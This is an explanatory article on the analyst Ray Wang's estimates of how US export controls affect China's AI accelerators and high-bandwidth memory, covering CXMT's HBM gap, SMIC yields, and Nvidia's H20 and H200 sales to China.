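# Ray Wang on AI chip export controls and China's semiconductor industry

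## Who is Ray Wang, and what do US chip controls restrict?

Ray Wang is a semiconductor analyst who writes about US export controls on AI chips, the memory those chips need, and China's attempt to make both itself. Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most capable AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, out of China. It also restricts many of the machines that Chinese factories would need to make their own. Whether the controls work depends on facts that are hard to establish from outside, such as how many accelerators China obtains and how far its factories trail those of Taiwan and South Korea. Much of Wang's work consists of estimating such numbers.

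### Career and main works

Futurum Group (2025), a technology research and advisory firm, announced on 17 June 2025 that it had hired Wang as research director for semiconductors, and its announcement gives the fullest account of his career. Wang had earlier worked in South Korea and Taiwan on semiconductors, supply chains and Asian geopolitics, and then took a master's degree in foreign service at Georgetown University, focusing on global business and technology. He also held posts in Washington at DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group, a consulting firm, and at two think tanks, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Just before joining Futurum, he was an independent analyst who advised technology firms and institutional investors.

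Wang was at Futurum Group only briefly. The firm lists reports by him up to 13 November 2025, and by 6 February 2026 he was listed second on the byline of an article from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI computing. He was still there in July 2026, when he spoke to CNBC as a SemiAnalysis analyst, according to Webull.

R "Ray" Wang, who founded Constellation Research in Silicon Valley, is a different person. According to NACD's speaker profile, *R “Ray” Wang*, he also comments on AI for CNBC and other outlets, so readers can tell which Wang is quoted in a news story about Nvidia or China only by his affiliation.

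Wang's writing on export controls starts with two articles for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. *Export Controls and HBM* estimated that China was six to eight years behind the leading makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor. It appeared in December 2024, the month the US government first put country-wide limits on HBM sales. *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, published on 17 April 2025, lowered the estimate to three or four years. Later that year, ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* recommended the second article to policymakers as a way to track China's progress.

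Wang's newsletter, SemiPractice, leans towards topics that interest investors. The issues from the second half of 2025 listed on Reletter deal mostly with company earnings and partnerships. The Futurum reports cover a wider range, from the market for data-centre chips to the risks facing foreign memory makers' Chinese factories (*Revocation of U.S. Waivers Raises Disruption Risk for Memory Players in China*). At SemiAnalysis, Wang returned to memory. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) traced a worldwide shortage, and *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), published in June, examined CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

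### Methods and their limits

Wang's simplest method is to compare companies' product histories. Samsung began mass production of HBM2, the second generation of HBM, in 2016, and fellow Korean company SK Hynix did so in 2018. CXMT began in 2024, six to eight years later, which is the gap given in the first ChinaTalk article. This gap measures how much later CXMT reached the same stage. It doesn't establish how long CXMT will need to catch up, because a follower can move faster than the pioneers did, or stall because it can't get a machine it needs. Wang nonetheless also used the figure as a rough forecast, adding that limits on equipment could push the date back.

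The April 2025 revision has its own weakness, because it relies on CXMT's planned dates for making newer generations of HBM (HBM3 in 2026 and HBM3E in 2027). It therefore compares products the leaders had already shipped with products CXMT had not yet made.

Wang estimates shipments by asking about activity at the firms that package and test accelerators before they reach customers. This gives him an early indication of sales that the chip's designer has not published. From checks of this kind in early March 2025, he calculated that Nvidia was on course to ship about 1.4 million H20s that year. The H20 is an accelerator with reduced computing power that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The results of these checks can change quickly. One based on data from mid-January had pointed to a sharp fall in H20 orders, but by early February the signal had reversed. Wang does not name the firms,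 so nobody else can repeat his checks.

Wang also draws on notes that banks and brokers write for investors. Goldman Sachs supplied market shares for HBM, and Morgan Stanley supplied a demand forecast. The date for CXMT's HBM3E came from a note by Hyundai Motor Securities in Seoul, which Wang qualified with "if true." That note alone accounts for the difference between a four-year gap and a three-year gap.

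The evidence improved when CXMT applied to sell shares in Shanghai and had to publish its accounts. Wang and colleagues compared the filings with SemiAnalysis's model of the memory industry and spoke with people in the industry. According to the filings, ordinary DRAM made up roughly 99% of CXMT's 2025 revenue. That fits the model's estimate that HBM took up only about 5,000 of the roughly 265,000 silicon wafers CXMT could process each month at the end of that year.

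Before those filings, Wang had far less information. In April 2025, he warned that scarce public data and the opacity of China's chip industry limit the precision of any outside estimate. He reported that Korean memory analysts had the same complaint. He also acknowledged leaving out several steps in stacking and bonding HBM, which he thought might trouble Chinese firms less than the steps he discussed.

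Wang has advised technology firms and investors, and SemiAnalysis sells the memory model that supplies many of the 2026 figures. One of the Futurum briefs listed under Wang's name was a joint project with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools. Customers like these have a financial stake in the answers, which is a good reason to confirm them with other sources.

### How an accelerator comes together

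An accelerator performs enormous numbers of calculations at once, but only as fast as data reaches it. Its speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from its memory each second. If bandwidth is low, the processor sits idle while it waits for data. This idle time is expensive because, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, each accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and a large data centre may hold 100,000 of them. The problem arises both in training a model and in inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers.

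The industry addresses this problem with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A memory maker stacks eight or twelve DRAM dies on a base die that controls the data going in and out. Each die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the layers are joined by through-silicon vias, which are tiny vertical connections through the silicon. The generations so far are HBM, HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4.

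A foundry, a factory that makes chips that other companies design, produces the processor. Foundries describe their technology by process node, such as 7 nanometres (nm), where a smaller number means a denser chip. They track yield, the share of finished chips that work, because each failed chip raises the cost of the working ones.

Processors and HBM are made separately, then joined in advanced packaging. A packaging plant places the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base called a substrate. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC calls its version CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. According to Wang, Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator has four HBM stacks packaged this way, and its successor, the 910C, has eight.

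| Part | What it does | Leading makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Carries out the calculations | TSMC | SMIC |
| HBM | Feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT |
| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics |

Nvidia designs its accelerators, and other companies manufacture them. Wang estimated that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up half the total cost of Nvidia's H100, the processor and packaging make up a combined 40%, and circuit boards and other materials make up the remaining 10%. CSIS noted that Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, has estimated about the same share for memory.

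Very few companies supply these parts, so a government that can influence them can cut off nearly all of the supply. SK Hynix and Samsung together hold more than 90% of the HBM market, and TSMC has about 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity. Patel and colleagues recount that there were about 20 significant DRAM makers in the mid-1990s. But factories cost billions of dollars and take years to build, and each slump in prices bankrupted some of the weaker firms until three or four were left. Wang estimates that Chinese accelerators used only about 1% of the world's HBM in 2024, and most of that came from Samsung.

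### What the United States restricts

The controls cover finished accelerators, memory, and the tools that make chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them. The so-called bans are usually licence requirements with a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS expects to refuse applications. According to CSIS, the rules as a whole aim to deny China the best AI chips, stop it from making substitutes, and let American firms keep some of their revenue by selling weaker products. The last aim explains why the rules rely so heavily on technical thresholds.

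The first rules, issued in October 2022, stopped sales to China of accelerators such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. They also restricted chipmaking tools, because a ban on chips achieves little if the buyer can import the machines and make the chips at home. BIS banned sales anywhere in China of equipment that is useful only for advanced chips. Companies could still sell equipment that is also used for older kinds of chip, except to factories doing advanced work.

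The most important tool is the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced type uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and its Dutch maker, ASML, cannot sell it to China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes 7 nm processors for Huawei with older deep ultraviolet machines. It relies on multipatterning, which prints one fine pattern in several rounds. Each extra round takes time and can introduce errors.

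In October 2023, a year after the first controls, BIS tightened the limits on accelerators, after Nvidia had adapted its products to fit under the original ones. It also stopped companies headquartered in China from buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in other countries, such as Vietnam. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the controls then in force (Fortune, 2025), but in April 2025 the government began to require a licence for that chip too. Renting computing power abroad remained a way round the rules until November 2026, when BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

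**December 2024.** Until this point Chinese firms could still buy HBM in bulk and mount it on processors of their own. The rules of 2 December 2024 aimed to end that, with Huawei's Ascend line as the chief target. BIS drew the line with a measure called memory bandwidth density:

$$\text{memory bandwidth density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth (gigabytes per second)}}{\text{area of the stack (square millimetres)}}$$

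The country-wide ban covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. For a stack that covers 100 square millimetres, the limit is 330 gigabytes a second. Officials told CSIS that they meant to allow HBM2, provided the buyer does not put it into AI chips. HBM2E and everything newer is over the limit.

The limit applies to memory sold separately. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) makes this distinction for HBM3E, which cannot legally be exported to China as a stand-alone product. Memory already mounted on an accelerator is covered by the rules for accelerators, so in early 2025 Nvidia could still ship H20s with HBM3 to China, while Huawei could not legally buy the same memory from Samsung.

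US export controls apply to Samsung and SK Hynix, which are South Korean, because both firms use American tools. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. In December 2024, BIS applied the same principle to chipmaking equipment, so a foreign machine can need a US licence if it contains even one chip made with American tools. Japan and the Netherlands, which have similar controls of their own, got an exemption for exports from their home markets, but South Korea did not.

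The same package added to the controls machines for making through-silicon vias, which are required to stack HBM, and more tools that help with multipatterning. BIS also told exporters to investigate their customers more carefully. Industry sources had told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others were obtaining American equipment through shell companies, and BIS has only a few hundred staff to oversee trillions of dollars of trade.

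Finally, BIS put 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese, on the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. By Wang's count, the government listed 768 Chinese entities between 2020 and April 2025. Huawei was already on the list by then, but CXMT, China's main hope for domestic HBM, was not.

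## What holds back China's production of AI chips and memory?

Since the December 2024 rules, Chinese accelerator designers have had two main lawful sources of modern HBM: stacks they bought before the ban and whatever Chinese factories can make. CXMT is the most likely domestic supplier, so the number of accelerators China can build without foreign memory depends largely on how far CXMT trails the Korean leaders.

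### The gap in high-bandwidth memory

The subtractions below lie behind Wang's estimate of December 2024, which used HBM2, and Wang's revision of April 2025, which used HBM3 and HBM3E.

| Generation | Leaders began | CXMT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 (Samsung), 2018 (SK Hynix) | 2024 | 8 or 6 years |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 2026 (planned) | 4 years |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 2027 (planned) | 3 years |

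Wang gives no starting year for the leaders' HBM3, so the 2022 in the table is simply the year that a four-year gap implies.

Wang's estimate of how far CXMT trails its rivals fell by three or four years between December 2024 and April 2025 because Wang switched from actual production to planned dates, not because CXMT had caught up by that much. The plan was ambitious. CXMT intended to move from HBM2 to HBM3 in two years, which had taken the leaders about six.

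Wang had some reason to take the plan seriously. In January 2025, the technology consultancy TechInsights had confirmed that CXMT could make DDR5, a current type of ordinary DRAM, about as densely as the leading manufacturers had in 2021. The same process can make the dies for HBM3. But CXMT's die was larger than its rivals', and nobody outside the company had verified its yield. CXMT also seemed to be skipping HBM2E, probably because most Chinese accelerators already used it and few sales would be left by the time CXMT was ready.

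From this, Wang forecast that CXMT would begin mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of 2026. He thought it was too early to make a forecast for HBM3E, but considered a launch before 2027 unlikely.

### A late start and a small market

Wang's first explanation for the gap, in December 2024, was underinvestment more than export controls. SK Hynix had been developing HBM since 2013, at first with the American chip designer AMD, and earned almost nothing from it for years. Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because the market looked too small. CXMT drew the same conclusion and stuck to ordinary DRAM.

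CXMT was also young. Zhu Yiming, an engineer who had returned from Silicon Valley, and the city government of Hefei launched it in 2016, the year Samsung began mass-producing HBM2. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT built its first DRAM on patents and documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and recruited engineers with experience in Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Hefei put up about 80% of the money for the first phase. Even after its first annual profit, in 2025, CXMT had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan. Some of the eight-year gap in HBM2 is therefore due to CXMT's late start. The US controls on chipmaking tools came only in October 2022, after Samsung had been mass-producing HBM2 for six years.

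CXMT's late start in HBM mattered more because its competitors could outspend it. Chinese accelerators created so little demand that CXMT had few HBM sales to pay for research, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could put their much larger revenue into the next generation. Wang did not expect foreign buyers to make up for the weak demand, because companies outside China can get better memory elsewhere and would worry about future US sanctions even if CXMT's product became competitive.

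By 2026, a worldwide shortage had made ordinary DRAM extremely profitable, which gave CXMT less reason to make HBM. Wang and colleagues calculated that ordinary DRAM earned CXMT higher margins than HBM would, and that a wafer of it yielded more than three times as many bits. Demand inside China was no longer the problem, since Chinese cloud companies were spending heavily on computing. One of them, Alibaba, was a major CXMT customer and owned nearly 4% of the company. CXMT's prospectus for its Shanghai share sale set out plans for 29.5 billion yuan and did not mention HBM. Li (2026), in *CXMT IPO leaves HBM off the funding list*, took this as a sign that CXMT was putting ordinary memory first. The sale in July raised 66.6 billion yuan, according to Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, so CXMT has money to spend on HBM if it wants to.

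Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT towards HBM. They forecast that the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to about 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, which would be 12% of the world's supply of HBM wafers. The 2026 figure is about 9% of CXMT's total capacity. In May, Korean industry sources thought the share was much higher, with CXMT converting about 20% of its DRAM output, according to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*.

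This makes it harder to judge the effect of export controls from CXMT's HBM output. A company that can sell every ordinary chip it makes at a record price has good reason to make little HBM, whatever machines it owns.

### Restricted machines

Wang expected the December 2024 controls on tools for through-silicon vias to slow CXMT as it tried to scale up. American toolmakers had also told their maintenance staff to leave CXMT's factories. But CXMT had stockpiled equipment, which Wang estimated would last through 2026 or 2027.

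Other analysts doubt that the via tools are much of a barrier. Aqib Zakaria, a semiconductor researcher writing for ChinaTalk, noted that current vias are 3 to 5 micrometres wide, while the Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises a machine that can etch them as narrow as 1 micrometre. But he warned that Chinese firms may exaggerate their specifications and that the machines may be slow. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report that Wang did not work on, that CXMT could still buy leading via equipment from Japanese suppliers. However, they thought well-aimed controls could greatly slow the conversion of ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, for which CXMT did not yet have the equipment.

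EUV lithography is harder to replace. DRAM makers name their recent processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, from oldest to newest. In 2025 CXMT was at 1z, which is good enough for HBM3, but HBM3E requires 1α or 1β. Wang thought that CXMT would eventually need EUV for the most advanced DRAM, and that without it the company could end up like SMIC, with poor yields, oversized dies and trouble expanding production.

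Yet Wang also gave the best counterexample, Micron, which introduced its 1α DRAM in 2021 without EUV. ChinaTalk's article adds that Micron relied on multipatterning with older deep ultraviolet machines through 1β and used EUV for just one layer of 1γ. If CXMT can follow the same route, the lack of EUV won't seriously hurt it until about HBM4E, two generations after HBM3E. The comparison is generous to CXMT, though, because Micron could buy every other machine it wanted and had decades more experience.

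So far CXMT seems to be managing. On 30 October 2026, it told investors that its fifth-generation process was in mass production and made at least 50% more chips per wafer than the previous one, Chen reported. Wang and colleagues class this process as equivalent to 1α. But its first products are low-power memory chips of the kind used in phones. HBM dies are larger and must meet stricter requirements, so a process that works for phone memory may still produce many bad HBM dies.

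The tool controls also cover foreign-owned factories in China. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC used to have waivers that let them bring in American equipment without a licence for each shipment. When Washington was considering revoking the waivers, Wang judged SK Hynix the most exposed (*Revocation of U.S. Waivers Raises Disruption Risk for Memory Players in China*, 2025). Its plant in Wuxi made about 40% of its DRAM and was moving to the 1α generation. Samsung's plant in Xi'an made 40–50% of its NAND, the flash memory that stores data when the power is off. TSMC had little to lose, since its Chinese plants brought in only 3.4% of its revenue.

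The US government did revoke the Korean firms' waivers that summer, with 120 days' notice, according to Evertiq (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC lost its waiver too. The government then softened the change for Samsung and SK Hynix, letting them submit a list of the equipment they need for the year for it to review, TrendForce reported. The worst case in Wang's report, a refusal that would freeze the plants at their current technology, had not happened. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, warned against restricting the Korean plants without also targeting CXMT and YMTC, China's main maker of NAND, according to TrendForce.

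### Stacking and packaging

In December 2024, Wang was worried about advanced packaging because TSMC was unlikely to do it for China's leading AI firms. The Chinese packagers JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics had methods similar to TSMC's, but it was unclear how well they worked. Eighteen months later, Wang and colleagues thought packaging was one of CXMT's more manageable problems, because the packagers face fewer export controls and CXMT had worked with Tongfu for some time.

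They now saw the main obstacle in stacking the DRAM dies themselves. Thin dies crack, warp under heat or bond badly, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. For CXMT's HBM3 with eight layers, they assumed that 35% of the dies pass testing on the wafer and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly:

$$0.35 \times 0.70 \approx 0.25$$

Only about a quarter of the potential output would be usable. They expected taller stacks to do worse. Each added layer is another chance for bonding to fail. If all assembly losses come from bonding and every layer has the same chance of success, a 70% yield for eight-layer stacks means each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only about 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

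Much of the remedy is practice. ChinaTalk's article said that CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method, which heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps between dies with a moulding compound. SK Hynix spent years developing its compound with the Japanese company Namics and has exclusive use of it, so CXMT has to find its own supplier and develop a compound in a similar way. Zakaria believed that the US did not restrict bonding machines. Patel and colleagues wrote that it did restrict the best ones, made by Hanmi of South Korea, but that CXMT could run older models more slowly at little extra cost. Either way, a lack of bonding machines doesn't seem to be stopping CXMT.

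### Processors or memory

Low yields at SMIC also limit production of the processor. In December 2024, Wang wrote that SMIC was struggling to make chips below 7 nm at commercially viable yields, and he expected CXMT to have similar trouble. A year later, ChinaTalk still described SMIC's yields below 7 nm as abysmal.

Patel and colleagues agreed that SMIC's yields were poor, even at 7 nm. Large processors such as Huawei's Ascend are especially hard to make there, because a single flaw can ruin a die and larger dies are more likely to have one. They nonetheless concluded in September 2025 that memory would limit production first, because SMIC could make up for poor yields by using more wafers. They estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that at most 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Huawei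 had also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the controls, and these kept it supplied while SMIC expanded.

Memory had no such slack. Patel and colleagues counted 13 million HBM stacks that China had bought from abroad. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 ban and its enforcement. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million of these chips. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. CXMT might then make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators, whereas SMIC's processors could have been enough for more than 5 million.

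This can be true alongside Wang's argument, because the two concern different limits. Wang was writing about whether SMIC could move beyond 7 nm, which limits how good each Chinese accelerator can be, while Patel and colleagues were counting how many 7 nm accelerators Huawei could finish. SMIC's limits may also affect memory production. From HBM4 onwards, the base die at the bottom of a stack increasingly needs an advanced process of the type used for processors, so ChinaTalk's article predicted that SMIC's weakness would hold back CXMT as well. CXMT could build the base die with DRAM technology instead, but that would reduce memory bandwidth by an estimated 10%.

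The memory calculation assumes no smuggling. In June 2026, however, Wang and colleagues wrote that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3 through foreign offices and partners in third countries. Some shipments reportedly arrived as partly assembled modules, and Chinese firms removed the memory and repackaged it with their own processors. China's total supply is therefore larger than CXMT's output plus the old stockpile, but nobody has published a reliable count of the additional stacks.

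### The HBM3 forecast against events

At first, CXMT seemed to be on schedule. It had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei by October 2025, according to DIGITIMES, and in January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that it planned mass production that year. But by spring CXMT was still testing HBM3 and had not ordered the materials needed for mass production, according to Korean reporting relayed by Mujtaba in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Tsai reported the same delay in *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*. In May, Newsquawk's Korean sources contradicted this, saying that eight-layer HBM3 would still enter mass production in 2026.

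Wang's later work supported the pessimists. On 23 June 2026, a week before the end of the forecast period, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3. They saw a growing chance that it would skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E, because customers would want more competitive memory by 2027. In July, Wang told CNBC that CXMT was "roughly four years behind" in HBM, Webull reported. That was the higher of the two estimates from April 2025, so by Wang's reckoning the gap had not narrowed in fifteen months.

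Reports soon supported the suggestion that CXMT might skip a generation. On 31 August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Chinese accelerator designer Cambricon were testing it, according to The Investor, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027. None of the three companies confirmed this. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, recounted a late October Reuters report that CXMT would start HBM3E production within two months even though only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, against about 70% at SK Hynix. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributed the decision to China's shortage of memory. The reported yield is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues had modelled for HBM3,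 and slightly better than they expected for the more difficult HBM3E.

On 25 November 2026, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Wang's forecast for HBM3 was therefore at least half a year too early, and it may never come true if CXMT abandons that generation. Wang may have been slightly too cautious about HBM3E, since a first product reached customers for testing in 2026.

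The same calculation now gives several estimates of CXMT's lag. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, so CXMT is two years behind if small batches count and at least three if they don't. In Benzinga's *China Is Coming For SanDisk* (2026), MS Hwang of Counterpoint Research said Chinese firms could manufacture HBM3 in the first half of 2027, which would make the gap for that generation five years. People familiar with CXMT put the overall gap at three to five years. Samsung and SK Hynix already make HBM4 and are sending customers samples of HBM4E. Wang's figure of four years is a reasonable midpoint, but yield and the number of wafers are more informative because they determine how many accelerators CXMT can supply with memory.

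Huawei may be getting HBM without waiting for CXMT to supply it. Downing reported that Huawei ships accelerators with its own HBM but does not name the memory's manufacturer. Huawei will also present a custom HBM design, with five wafers bonded directly on top of one another, at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*. This is a research design, and it is not clear from the conference paper who could mass-produce it.

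## How do Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's, and what did the H20 ban change?

In April 2025, just after the US government began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, Wang compared it with the Huawei accelerators that Chinese firms could buy instead. A single Huawei Ascend 910B performed roughly as well as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. But in a cluster, where many accelerators share one job, the 910B delivered only about 40% of the H20's performance. Wang considered the newer 910C competitive in calculation and memory, but it was unclear how widely Chinese firms had adopted it.

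### From one chip to a cluster

The 40% figure is surprising because the H20 does arithmetic slowly. According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H20 performs 148 trillion. A chip that matches the A100 should therefore be about twice as fast as the H20.

Wang said this was because Nvidia's chips were more reliable and worked together more efficiently in large clusters, and because Chinese engineers knew Nvidia's software well. Efficiency in a cluster depends heavily on the network. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many, and the chips exchange results after each step. If a chip calculates for 10 milliseconds and waits 15 milliseconds for data, it reaches only 40% of its rated speed. Reliability matters most in training, where one failed chip or cable can stop the whole run and force engineers to restart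 from the last saved copy.

Software determines how the work is divided among the chips and how much of the waiting can overlap with calculation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

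Memory bandwidth may be a simpler explanation for Wang's 40% figure. Epoch AI's figures imply a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second for the 910C, which combines two 910B processors, so a 910B should have about 1.6, or 40% of the H20's 4. Wang doesn't say what task the 40% refers to. If it refers to inference, the 910B could fall that far behind even with perfect software and networking. Training depends more on calculation, so the other explanations would have to account for the gap there.

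### Why Chinese firms wanted the H20

Wang said the H100 had about 6.7 times the computing power of the H20. This matches the published specifications, which are 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H20, according to TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), and 1,979 trillion for the H100. Yet Wang reported that Chinese firms preferred the H20 for inference because it had more memory and memory bandwidth. Demand for it rose in early 2025 as companies adopted reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

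A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, from memory. This limits its speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and the chip reads all of them for every token. That makes 70 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of either chip. Nvidia's specifications give the H20 a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 3,350, so the limits are:

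$$\text{H20: } \frac{4000}{70} \approx 57 \qquad\qquad \text{H100: } \frac{3350}{70} \approx 48$$

The H20 is about 19% faster. Before mass production began, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) estimated its advantage in inference at over 20% in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. Its slow processor hardly matters here because each token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total, and the H20 could do that more than 2,000 times a second if the data arrived fast enough.

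This is the best case for the H20, because it assumes a single user. Operators usually serve many users at once, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each of them. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. The real crossover may be higher, because the chip must also read each conversation's stored context separately, and long chains of reasoning make that context larger. The H20 is a poor choice for training large models, where calculation matters more.

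### How many H20s reached China

Wang had estimated from checks with packaging and testing firms that about 1.4 million H20s would ship in 2025. Wang separately estimated, without showing the calculation, that China could have obtained about 600,000 of them by June. The two estimates are consistent, since 1.4 million a year is about 117,000 a month, or 583,000 by the end of May. Wang also wrote that China had obtained more than 1 million H20s since shipments began in the second quarter of 2024.

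The total is plausible. Epoch AI estimated in an earlier article that about 1 million Nvidia GPUs were legally delivered to China in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s (an older model for the Chinese market). Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year. The estimate of 1.4 million is harder to check because the licence requirement interrupted the shipments. It may also overstate what Chinese firms needed for the year, since Wang suspected that some were buying early in case of a ban.

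Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein thought the ban made no sense, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Chip Ban Won't Stop China's AI Momentum, Say Analysts*. They argued that the H20 already performed well below Chinese alternatives and that banning it would give the market to Huawei. Their industry enquiries suggested that most companies could carry on without the H20.

Bernstein's ranking holds for raw computing power, but it doesn't explain why Chinese firms had bought over a million H20s. One reason may be that switching is hard. The analysts themselves cite a Chinese company that needed 200 engineers and six months to move from Nvidia to Huawei, and still reached only 90% of its previous performance. Huawei also couldn't have made enough chips to replace the missing H20s in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascends of all types that year, little more than half the number of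 H20s that Wang had expected Nvidia to ship.

Their argument is stronger over several years. Once a company has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips, it has less reason to return to Nvidia. The company's engineers also find faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the chips easier for the next customer to use.

### From the H20 ban to the H200

The April 2025 licence requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, the features that made the H20 good at inference. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Wang thought Nvidia was unlikely to get licences for the H20 or anything more powerful.

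That forecast held for three months, until NVIDIA announced in July that it would resume H20 sales after the government had assured it of licences. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, gave a reason close to Bernstein's, saying that the H20 was outdated and Huawei was making "huge strides", according to The Star's *Nvidia says it will resume sales of 'H20' AI chips to China* (2025). Patel and colleagues reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason. China had cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States, and Lutnick said the chip sales were needed to restart them. If he was right, China had used its own export restrictions to loosen the American ones.

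The reversal did not restore normal trade. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. Trump then offered to allow sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue, but in late August Nvidia still didn't know whether it could sell the chips, according to *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025).

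On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had pointed out that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. The US began reviewing applications individually in January 2026 and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

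The Chinese government then became the main obstacle. China was already trying to use more domestic chips when the US approved the H200 (Counterpoint Research, *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China’s AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?*, 2025). In July 2026, deliveries were still negligible even though more buyers had US licences (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). China let in the first H200s in August under its own import licences. The US had licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

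By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. These figures come from Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

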